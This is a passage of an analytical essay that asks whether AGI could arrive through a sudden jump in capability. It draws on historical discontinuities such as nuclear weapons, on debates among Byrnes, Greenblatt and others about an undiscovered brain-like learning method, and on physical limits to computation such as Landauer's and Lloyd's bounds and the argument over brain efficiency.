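Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a real jump. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match the effect of one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the rating of chemical explosives rose from roughly 0.5 to 2. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, which gives it a rating of about 4,500.

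Going from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 is about eleven more, which would have taken about 5,600 years at that pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and estimates about 7,000 years. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend still give more than 3,000.

The jump was so large because nuclear weapons used a new source of energy. Chemical explosives rearrange the bonds between atoms, which releases a few electronvolts per molecule. Splitting a uranium or plutonium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts. The Nagasaki explosion came from splitting only about a kilogram of plutonium.

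A threshold explains why nobody had built much weaker atomic bombs first. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each split causes k more on average, one split leads to kⁿ splits in the nth round. After 10,000 rounds, the reaction has almost died out if k = 0.999, but has grown to about 22,000 splits per round if k = 1.001. In a bomb k is close to 2, so about eighty rounds, which take less than a millionth of a second, are enough to split a kilogram. Below a certain mass of plutonium, too many neutrons escape and k stays under 1, so using a slightly smaller lump can prevent the explosion instead of slightly weakening it.

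Timing also mattered, because competition could not produce weaker nuclear weapons before anyone knew such weapons were feasible. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission at the end of 1938, and the first bomb exploded less than seven years later. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as anyone realised it was feasible, so it must already have been worth building when the idea arrived. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* adds that a few years earlier even physicists had generally thought such weapons impossible.

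Turning the idea into a bomb still took a lot of work. About 90% of the cost of the American Manhattan Project went on factories and on making the uranium and plutonium. A comment on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* counts this growth in production as part of the technical progress that the bomb required. It also notes that a plutonium bomb of the simplest design would have been too long to fit in an aircraft, so the engineers had to invent a different design. The jump looked sudden to the public because the government had kept six years of work secret.

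The bomb was not a bargain either. By 1946 the United States had made nine bombs of about 20 kilotons each, for a total of roughly $20 billion in 2014 prices. That is

$20 billion / 180,000 tons ≈ $111,000

for the equivalent of each ton of TNT. One more bomb would have cost about $335 million, or $16,800 a ton. Real TNT had cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920, in the same prices. The comparison is rough, since the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but AI Impacts finds no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. Measured by energy per kilogram, progress leapt by thousands of years. Measured by energy per dollar, it may not have moved at all.

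### How far this record applies to AI

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its 32% is closer to an upper limit for technology in general. But it found more cases as it kept searching, going from about five verified jumps of more than ten years' progress in 2018 to fifteen clear ones by 2020. Grace came to think that jumps are more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

The 32% is also the chance of a large jump at any time in a history that may run for centuries, so someone forecasting AGI needs a different number. In the survey, large, clear jumps happened at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or 1% in ten years, but accounted for about 14% of all progress. If AGI is a level that AI must pass sooner or later, 14% is the better starting point, because a jump includes far more progress than an ordinary year. The true figure for technology in general is probably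 lower, given how AI Impacts chose its cases.

The survey also leaves out jumps of less than ten years' progress, but AI advances so fast that even a jump of three years' progress would mean a thousandfold gain in effective compute.

Whether progress looks like a jump depends on the measure, and believers in continuity can nearly always find one that stays smooth. The first Atlantic telegraph took sixteen hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of its time if ships grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on the curve for warships, which had been growing at an accelerating rate.

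Which measure matters depends on the purpose. Economics gives good reason to expect smooth progress in what customers pay for, but much less reason to expect it in abilities that nobody sells or tests. In 1945, a general might have found the atomic bomb less of a break than a physicist did, because about 300 bombers had burned much of Tokyo in one night that March, killing around 100,000 people. But after August a single aircraft could do that much damage, a change nobody could have predicted from steady prices for explosives.

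People who think AI is a special case often point out that software is easy to copy, so the first AGI could become a million AGIs almost overnight. AI Impacts answers that this is true of all software. A new audio player can also spread to millions of computers, but it replaces one that was nearly as good. Copying makes an existing jump larger without creating one. This seems right, and it means the first AGI would have to be much better than the systems already running on the same chips to cause a jump.

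A sudden jump is less likely if AGI comes from methods that companies already spend heavily on. AGI would then resemble chess programs and particle accelerators, which large groups of people improved year after year. If it comes from a method that hardly anyone is working on, as Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes expect, nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. How likely a jump is therefore depends largely on whether a very valuable idea can go unnoticed for long.

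### Simple inventions that came late

Byrnes answers that valuable ideas do go unnoticed, and gives wheels on suitcases as an example. Wheeled suitcases needed no new science, and people have had wheels for more than 5,000 years and luggage for longer. Yet Bernard Sadow, who worked for a luggage company, applied for a patent on one only in 1970. His had four small wheels and a strap, and it tended to fall over. In 1987 an airline pilot, Robert Plath, turned the case upright and gave it two wheels and a long handle.

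Other examples are easy to find. In 1817 Karl Drais put two wheels in line under a wooden beam, sat on it and pushed himself along with his feet. A competent wheelwright could have built this ancestor of the bicycle centuries earlier. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and within two months the death rate fell from 18% to about 2%. Many doctors rejected the idea for decades.

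The late invention of the wheeled suitcase is weak evidence about AI. It came late partly because wheels are of little use on cobbles and stairs, and large airports with smooth floors were themselves recent. Travellers who could afford much luggage also used to pay porters to carry it. A few people had tried wheeled luggage before Sadow, without much success. The reward for inventing it was modest, and no laboratories full of researchers were competing to make luggage easier to move.

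Handwashing is harder to dismiss. The benefit was enormous, the method cost almost nothing, and thousands of trained people worked on the problem every day. They missed it because they had the wrong theory of disease, and because the women who died could not pay anyone to find a better one. So experts who share a mistaken theory can be slow to discover something, even when the benefit is large. AI researchers could share one too, but unlike the doctors of 1847, they can test an odd idea on a small model in an afternoon, and a company stands to earn billions from whatever works.

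Simple ideas have also come late in AI, but not by much. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of a model in the GPT-3 family, and its score on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 18% to 79%. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers about two years earlier, and some users had already noticed that it did better when asked to show its working. So even in a crowded field, an easy and valuable trick went without a proper test for perhaps two years, whereas the wheeled suitcase took decades to appear.

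The late inventions therefore weaken Christiano's premise but don't overturn it. They make jumps of a year or two of progress quite plausible, even among ideas that are cheap to test. A much larger jump would need an idea that thousands of well-paid researchers had overlooked for many years. Researchers are more likely to overlook a method that shows no benefit until most of it has been built, because each small experiment would fail and they would have reason to stop.

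## The argument that a sudden jump is possible

People who expect a sudden jump think that general intelligence may depend on an idea that looks useless until most of it works. They argue that intelligence is a special case, and rarely claim that sudden jumps are common in technology. Their best evidence is the human brain, which evolved from an ape's brain fairly quickly and which nobody yet understands.

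### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky has long pointed to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their ancestors separated six or seven million years ago, so the differences evolved in about the last 1% of the time that animals have had nervous systems. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same parts in a similar arrangement. The difference in ability is much larger than it would be if ability rose in proportion to brain size, since chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites and humans have travelled to the Moon. A small change in design had enormous effects, and on this view AI developers could stumble on a similar one.

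AI Impacts answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science or engineering, and early humans were not obviously much better at surviving and reproducing than other apes. A breeder selecting for human-like success could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like people but somewhat less capable. AI developers select for the abilities they want, so they should see the weaker versions first.

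AI Impacts also doubts that individual brainpower explains most of the difference. Because people have language, each generation starts from what the last one learned, and no one worked out alone how to reach the Moon. If this is the main human advantage, language models have already had much of the benefit, since they train on the written record. Someone on Yudkowsky's side can fairly reply that the capacity for language itself came from a small change in the brain. But people then took tens of thousands of years to get from language to farming, so even this change didn't have its largest effects at once.

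Brain size alone is a weaker argument for a sudden jump. The increase in size from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was far bigger than that from chimpanzee to human. AI Impacts argues that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using huge amounts of it at any given level of ability, because they wouldn't leave such an easy improvement until last. Scale could cause a jump only if something else changed first, such as a new algorithm that suddenly made the extra hardware much more useful.

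### Whether intelligence needs its last part

General intelligence might depend on several parts working together, just as a word processor is no use to a writer when only half of it is built. If so, researchers could improve most of the parts for years with little gain in capability, then see a sudden jump when they added the last one.

In the comments under Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), one reader argued that the parts of the brain must be useful separately, because evolution builds things out of small changes that each help. Another replied that the order matters. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that all ran, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the final piece. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position. The first reader had also conceded that a single step might have supplied most of the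 value.

Some methods might also look bad until late in a single training run. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large networks on small, carefully filtered datasets, with unusually large adjustments at each step. Gwern expects such a network to perform "poorly up until the end" and then generalise much as people do. This is only a proposal, but it shows how researchers could miss a good method, because they normally test ideas on small, short runs to save money and would drop one that did badly there.

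In a 2023 talk, Yudkowsky guessed that superintelligence was between zero and two breakthroughs away, each about as large as the transformer. If the number is zero, present methods will reach it by steady improvement, though perhaps quickly. If it is one, the breakthrough will be added to systems that already know more than any person and work much faster, so the first AGI could be superhuman in many ways from the start.

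However, the first version of a new part usually works badly. By November 2023, OpenAI had a prototype of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It released the first one, o1, in September 2024, and the other leading developers adopted the approach during 2025. Reasoning was arguably the largest advance of those years, and it took about two years to spread.

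### Byrnes's undiscovered method

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, has set out the most detailed recent case for a jump. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* has five premises:

1. The brain uses a learning method that can do things present AI cannot, such as building a billion-dollar company or founding a science without outside help.
2. The method is fairly simple.
3. Nobody has found it, and language models will not turn into it however large they become.
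4. It needs very little computing power.
5. Once it does anything that impresses AI researchers, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away.

Thirty person-years is sixty people working for six months. Byrnes reads *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, as estimating the same gap at millions of person-years. He expects the method to go from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence within two years, and possibly within one training run.

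This is also his answer to Christiano, who expects weaker systems to transform the economy first. Byrnes thinks the weaker systems would be worse than the language models already on sale, so few people would buy them. He also expects the research to be cheap, so the developers would need little early income and could spend their time on the next version.

Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, Byrnes's doesn't rely on AI improving itself. Developers with a human-level system could enlarge it, speed it up and run a million cooperating copies, which he thinks would already amount to superintelligence.

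### Whether brains learn better than AI

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person encounters about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading AI models train on at least 50,000 times as many tokens.

One possible explanation is that brains are simply bigger. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, and larger models do learn more from each token. Patel uses the scaling law that DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla to check how much this could explain. It has the form

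error = floor + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. When a developer divides its compute between the two in the best way, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. It could therefore manage with less data by a factor of

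1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Companies often use a smaller model and more text than this optimum. For a model trained on fifty times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the factor rises to about a hundred. Both figures are far below 50,000, so brains are not just very large language models, unless the law fails well outside the range in which DeepMind measured it.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most such comparisons are unfair. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of seeing, moving and handling objects. The post describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, in which people finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers hid the visual cues that show what the objects are, people needed more than twenty minutes. Hiding most of these cues had little effect on an AI program that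 learned by trial and error, because it had never relied on them.

In the comments under the post, Byrnes compared people and learning programs given the same amount of experience. He argued that no general learning program can spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argued, companies would have used it because it would have been much easier than what they did. The post's author agreed that some ideas are missing, but thought there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computers in Tesla's cars.

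There is good evidence that brains use methods AI lacks, but much less evidence that those methods need little computing power. The post argues that most ways of learning from less data would need more of it.

### Whether the method is simple and undiscovered

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each, while the largest AI models take up terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to contain a trained mind and must mostly describe how to build one that learns. Byrnes adds that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, which he thinks all run more or less the same learning method.

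This is a loose limit on complexity, since even 1% of the genome comes to 7.5 megabytes, or thousands of pages of text. One of his readers pointed out that this leaves plenty of room for twenty separate innovations, each hard to find and each making an AI somewhat better. AI Impacts also objects that jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear long after they first became possible. He mentions late inventions such as the wheeled suitcase, and also the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that carried a $1 million prize and was still unproved when he wrote. He argues that many able people can fail to solve a problem for a long time even if it has a simple answer, since many proofs look elegant only in hindsight.

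In the same essay, Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids like search engines and programming tools. He also described existing human knowledge as a natural ceiling for them, since they learn mainly by imitating human text. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he still holds that most of their ability comes from imitation. Even if he is right about that, the AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that Genewein and colleagues describe suggests that the ceiling is higher than he thought.

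AI could therefore find the new learning method before people do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that AI systems that are superhuman at AI research will develop a method that needs no more examples than a person does. Byrnes doubts this, but says it would make little difference to him because the jump would still follow. It would matter to everyone else, though, because AI would already have changed the world a great deal by then, as Christiano expects, and people would have had more warning.

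### How an overhang turns one idea into a jump

Byrnes guesses that training AGI will take a thousand times less compute than training the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his guess implies about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could do that much computation in about two months. He expects that tens of thousands of groups could afford it.

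He doesn't defend this figure in the essay. It rests on his view of which of the brain's computations matter. It can be right only if most of the brain's detail is irrelevant, because a gaming chip with 32 gigabytes of memory can store only one number for every 3,000 synapses.

A less extreme figure shows how an overhang would work. According to one comment under the essay, the computation in a human lifetime is roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as GPT-3's training used. Suppose the leading language models are trained with 10^27 FLOP and would need 10^30 to match human experts at everything, and someone finds a method that needs only 3 × 10^23.

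A thousand H100s could finish the first full run in about nine days. The result would match a language model trained with a thousand times the compute of the current leaders, which is three years of progress if effective compute normally grows tenfold a year. The method would also be about 3 million times as efficient as the old one. If that advantage held at larger scales, a company that gave the new method its full 10^27 FLOP would have the equivalent of more than 10^33 without adding any chips. This would add another three and a half years of progress.

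If each copy needed one H100, the company could run 100,000 copies in a data centre with 100,000 H100s as soon as training ended. The copies could immediately use the internet's text, existing programming tools and even the old language models.

Published knowledge could be an overhang too. Byrnes points to some 100,000 papers that describe the brain in great detail. Researchers can't do much with them now, because they have no overall theory of how the brain works. He expects that once they had one, they could look up the brain's solution whenever their program got stuck.

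In this example, the total is six and a half years of progress, which is a real discontinuity but smaller than the ten years that AI Impacts looks for. If language models could not match human experts at any scale, as Byrnes believes, the jump would have no definite size on this measure.

The example assumes that the method works efficiently from the start. If the first version needed a thousand times as much compute, a run would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than half of what xAI used for Grok 4. Only the richest companies could try it, and they would have much less spare hardware for a second jump. The method might also run poorly on existing chips, which would shrink the overhang further.

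### How far the first success is from superintelligence

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1* that a weaker, less efficient version of any new method will come first. He expects a system trained on a large cluster to be able to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He thinks that going from a thousand times less efficient than the brain to equally efficient will take a lot of work, even if the basic idea is simple. He notes that a 30-page guide could explain most of how modern language models work, yet they took years to develop.

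Byrnes accepts that the method will work badly before it works well, but he doesn't think the bad versions will impress anyone, since language models can already do so much. A brain-like system would have to work out nearly everything for itself, so he thinks any fault that kept it from superintelligence would also keep it from competing with language models. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. Taking a program like that far beyond skilled human play required little more work than the large amount needed to reach it.

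Greenblatt interprets AI progress in Go differently. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to above the best in roughly 25 hours of one training run, but he warns that timings within a run can make progress look faster than it is. He measures skill in standard deviations, a unit of how widely players differ, and estimates that ten times the compute raised the program's skill by two to four standard deviations. Going from a skilled player (two above the median) to a strongly superhuman program (7.5 above it) would then take 30 to 300 times the compute.

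For AI in general he expects slower gains near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. To cover the same 5.5 standard deviations, developers would need

10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000

times the compute. At tenfold a year that takes more than four and a half years. A group that had started on a thousand chips could cover a hundredfold of it at once by moving to a data centre with 100,000, but it would have to find the rest through better methods or more hardware.

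Greenblatt also expects developers to combine early brain-like methods with imitation of human data, which would make the methods useful sooner and spread the gains over a longer period. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with these methods, just as a person who hears something confusing would understand less if she automatically repeated it instead of asking what it means. Greenblatt is more convincing, because companies have good reason to try many combinations and only one has to work.

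Byrnes took up the question of efficiency again in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). His main example is nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He divides the 600-fold saving roughly as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
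| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code better suited to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

More generally, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, add up to at most about a factor of ten. He infers that researchers get close to the limit of a new method quickly, so a brain-like method wouldn't spend years a thousand times less efficient than it could be. He also expects such a method to depend far less on prepared training data. He admits that he has never trained a language model and that the analogy is not strong evidence.

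The same numbers could support Greenblatt. A tenfold improvement since 2018 is about 30% a year, and it took a field with thousands of researchers. If a brain-like method began a thousand times too inefficient and improved at that rate, it would need 26 years to catch up. Better code would shorten this, and Byrnes thinks it can make a careless first version about twenty times faster. But his figure of 0 to 30 person-years is plausible only if the first working version is already close to the limit, and he has given little evidence that it would be.

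### What Byrnes said in 2026

In February 2026, Byrnes gave an interview to a software engineer who had recently started using AI coding agents and was so impressed that he had almost stopped reading his own code. Byrnes had not installed an agent himself, but he believed the reports.

He used to say that language models would "plateau", but now thought this had been the wrong word, because they might keep improving at many things without ever matching the brain at others. He said he had made no firm forecast of how far they would get, but supposed that their abilities would have surprised him. Asked whether AI would take over 80% of salaried jobs within a few years, he said he would bet against it, though he was not extremely confident.

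Byrnes's main argument had not changed. People built science from nothing over thousands of years, each idea resting on earlier ones, and he doubted that millions of language models sealed in a box for as long could do the same. What a model works out during a task stays in its temporary working text, which has limited space. To build on it indefinitely, the model would have to keep changing its parameters, and he thought training on its own conclusions would gradually lock in its mistakes. He still expected a different kind of AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence within a year or two.

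This version of his view is easier to reconcile with the progress of 2026, because a model can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems and write most everyday software without doing what he says models can't do. It is also harder to test, because nobody can run an experiment that seals a million models in a box for a thousand years.

### What would count as evidence before a jump

Byrnes expects very little warning before a sudden jump, so the absence of a promising rival to language models is only weak evidence against his view.

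Researchers can already study two questions about the past that bear on these arguments. AI Impacts would take the ape argument more seriously if individual people turned out to be far better than apes at mental skills that evolution was plausibly selecting for. It would take the idea of a simple core of intelligence more seriously if very simple inventions turned out to have often caused jumps that historians had missed.

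Language models can be tested more directly. In the interview, Byrnes imagined spending a year inventing a complicated programming language and keeping it off the internet, and guessed that a coding agent would be worse at using it than he was. He also doubted that a language model could learn to control an oddly shaped robot with a joystick after a month's practice. If models passed such tests, and kept building on what they had learned for months, his claim that they lack something essential would be seriously weakened. The claim would fail completely if they could build a company with $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, which was his original example. If much larger models kept failing the same tests, his case would be stronger.

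Early results from a new method would also help show whose view is right. A program that learned many unrelated skills on a few chips, from about as much experience as a person has, would support Byrnes, even if it were worse than language models at everything people pay for. Greenblatt's forecast would look more plausible if the first such program needed one of the world's largest data centres and improved over several versions. Byrnes also argues that researchers with a correct and complete theory of the cortex could build a simulation that does whatever the cortex does. Existing simulations are toy models. If one began to solve practical problems that language models could not, he estimates that superintelligence would be at most about two years away.

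## How much room the laws of physics leave

Byrnes treats the human brain as proof that a better way of learning exists. The brain also proves that physics allows general intelligence to run on about as much power as a dim light bulb. The Lifeboat essay claims that physics will prevent any sudden leap beyond present systems. Physicists have calculated several limits on what any computer could do, so we can check this claim with numbers.

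### The heat of erasing a bit

Computers discard information constantly. A circuit that adds 2 and 3 outputs 5, and nobody can tell from the 5 whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that discarding information must release heat, as Physics World explains. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. So when a computer sets a bit to 0 regardless of what it held before, the difference between the two old states has to go somewhere, and it ends up as random motion in the surroundings. The least possible heat per erased bit is

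k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The amount is so small that physicists first measured it half a century later. Johnston (2012), in *Wiping data will cost you energy*, describes the experiment, in which they used a laser to hold a tiny bead in a trap with two wells and tracked it as it flipped between them.

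Present chips are nowhere near this limit. According to Nvidia, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin chips can perform 7 × 10^20 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Each operation therefore uses

10^8 / (7 × 10^20) ≈ 1.4 × 10^−13 joules

The chip alone is slightly more efficient. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts its power draw at about 1.8 kilowatts, which works out to roughly 10^−13 joules per operation.

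Forethought assumes that one such operation erases about ten bits, because a multiplication takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs only one, and loses a little more along the way. Landauer's minimum for the whole operation is about 2.9 × 10^−20 joules, and the Rubin data centre uses five million times as much. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 40 million kilowatt-hours at that data centre's best efficiency, but only 8 kilowatt-hours at Landauer's limit, which is roughly a day's electricity for a small household.

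Even this limit applies only to computers that erase information. A circuit that output one of the original numbers along with their sum would lose nothing, since subtraction would recover the other number. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation in such reversible steps. Engineers have built small reversible circuits that waste less energy than ordinary ones. But every real computer makes errors, and correcting them erases information.

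### Lloyd's bound for a kilogram of matter

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computer can run. Any physical system needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this time gets shorter as the system's energy rises. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, uses this to derive a maximum speed for any computer:

operations per second ≤ 2E / (πħ)

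Here E is the computer's energy and ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, so a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. This limit is the same for any design. If engineers divided the energy among more circuits, each would run more slowly and the total would stay the same.

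This bound has no practical effect on anything engineers build. Almost all the energy in an ordinary computer is in the mass of its atoms and isn't used for computing. To reach the bound, the machine would have to convert all its mass into energy, at a temperature of about 600 million degrees. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

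Lloyd also considers a kilogram of matter that stays solid. If each of its 10^25 atomic nuclei stored one bit and could flip it 10^15 times a second, the total would be 10^40 operations a second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, Landauer's limit implies that the machine would give off at least 3 × 10^19 watts or so, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. To reach that speed, its operations would have to be almost perfectly reversible, and nobody knows how to build such a machine.

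### Whether the brain is already near the limit

The properties of real wires and switches might set a much closer limit. Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows, and he expects engineers to do far better than the brain. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied both brains and AI hardware, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency possible for a conventional computer of its size.

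The answer could affect how suddenly AI improves. If a machine as good as the brain could still become a million times more efficient, Cannell estimates that about two decades of hardware progress would remain after AGI arrived, and AI might make that progress much faster. If the brain is already near the physical limit, engineers will have made most of the possible improvements by the time they match it, leaving little room for a sudden jump.

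Cannell argues that a switch using only Landauer's minimum energy would be useless, because noise from heat would put it in the wrong state about half the time. That minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules). At 0.1 electronvolts, a switch still fails about once in a hundred times. Cannell puts the energy for reliable switching at about 1 electronvolt, some fifty times the minimum.

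He then applies this to wires, treating a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use roughly 1 electronvolt to pass a bit along. That comes to about 10^−13 joules per bit per millimetre, which is close to what wires in real chips use. By his figures, the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, with each wire carrying around ten bits a second, so the wiring alone needs about 1 watt.

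Synapses need energy too. Cannell compares each one to an analog multiplier, a device that represents a number by an amount of electric charge. To be accurate to 8 bits, it needs about 100,000 charged particles, enough for random variation to average out. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second, and that these need between 0.1 and 1 watt. This brings the total minimum to 1 or 2 watts, compared with his estimate of about 10 watts for the brain's actual consumption.

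The energy used by wires is also why Cannell thinks chips are badly organised for this work. A brain stores the strength of each connection in the synapse that uses it, whereas an AI chip fetches these numbers from separate memory. If that memory were three centimetres away, reading a brain-sized network once would take about 3,000 joules, and reading it a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts.

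### The replies to Cannell

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the LessWrong writer DaemonicSigil, disputes each of these steps. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier to protect it from noise, but a computer can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics requires only Landauer's minimum to escape as heat. Multiplication does not have to be analog either. DaemonicSigil calculates that a digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 by Cannell's method. Moving a bit also does not erase it. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy.

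Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which do waste the whole energy of a bit when they erase it, and conceded that he should have said so every time. This is a large concession, because if the brain is near the limits of conventional chips but not those of thermodynamics, future inventors may be able to do much better by building a different kind of computer.

DaemonicSigil then modeled a way to erase a bit reliably using much less than 1 electronvolt, by lowering the barrier and then slowly raising the energy of the unwanted state. Mike Frank, a reversible computing researcher whose work both sides had cited, commented under *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*. He agreed that a computer could in theory get closer to Landauer's minimum than ordinary designs do, but warned that each erasure would generally take longer and that the control machinery might itself use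 a lot of energy. He thought reversible computing was more promising but still unproven in practice.

Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, took up the matter of wires in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. The energy lost in sending a bit down a wire rises with the square of the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and chips use the same voltage on their wires for convenience. A signal of about 0.7 millivolts would still stand out clearly from the noise. The wires therefore lose about

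(500 / 0.7)² ≈ 500,000

times more energy than they have to. To avoid this, engineers would need billions of tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch. Byrnes thinks several designs are sound in principle but doesn't expect to see them in commercial chips soon. He regards the match between Cannell's figure and real chips as a coincidence, since his own calculation from ordinary voltages gives a similar number.

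Another participant, spxtr, found a counterexample in a manufacturer's catalogue. A 1-watt signal sent down 100 metres of a certain coaxial cable loses 0.906 watts as heat, and the cable can carry up to about 160 billion bits a second. That is roughly 6 × 10^−17 joules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of the lowest figure Cannell's theory allows. The cable is far too thick to put on a chip, but if Cannell's figure were a limit set by physics, it would apply to thick cables too.

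Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had offered a prize for checking Cannell's argument, and Cannell helped fund it. According to the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and the forecaster Ege Erdil each won $150. Oldenziel, who calls himself a layman on the subject, had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view. After the debate he was much more sceptical and thought the model of wires as tiles was probably invalid.

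The replies are convincing about physics, but they do less to weaken Cannell's forecast for ordinary chips. In 2021 he thought these chips were only one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit. Forethought expects AI to advance much further than Cannell does, yet it uses a similar figure, an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times more efficient.

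Energy efficiency may matter less than either side assumed. One reply in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* points out that an AGI using a thousand times as much power as a brain would still cost less to run than a minimum-wage worker. At 20 kilowatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour. Cannell answered that the world's entire power output, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would run only 250 million such machines. Even that limit would allow far more machines than the world has human researchers.

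### How much room Forethought finds

Forethought measures the remaining room in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Main basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13 | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | About 2 for present kinds of chip, 6 in total | Epoch AI's forecast, then Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | Sunlight that reaches Earth |
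| Chip production in space | 9 more | Total output of the Sun |

The figure of 6 for chip technology comes from the same comparison as the Rubin figure. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, and Forethought assumes that chips now perform about 10^13. Reversible computers could go further.

Forethought estimates that AI chips use between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these leave room for chip production to grow by a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Collecting all the Sun's light would multiply that by about another billion.

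Software, chip technology and production on Earth together account for 24 orders of magnitude, or 33 with the rest of the Sun's output. These are limits on what physics and engineering might eventually allow if nobody chose to stop. Forethought presents them as rough research notes, and the software figure, which is the largest, doesn't follow from any law of physics.

### Rebuilding the software estimate

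The estimate starts with the amount of computation a person does while learning. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and learning takes thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, the total is

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Forethought then assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 FLOP, and that each operation would be about as useful as one in the brain. Such a model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves 5 orders of magnitude of room for improvement. Forethought added 4 to 12 more for ways of learning better than people do. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

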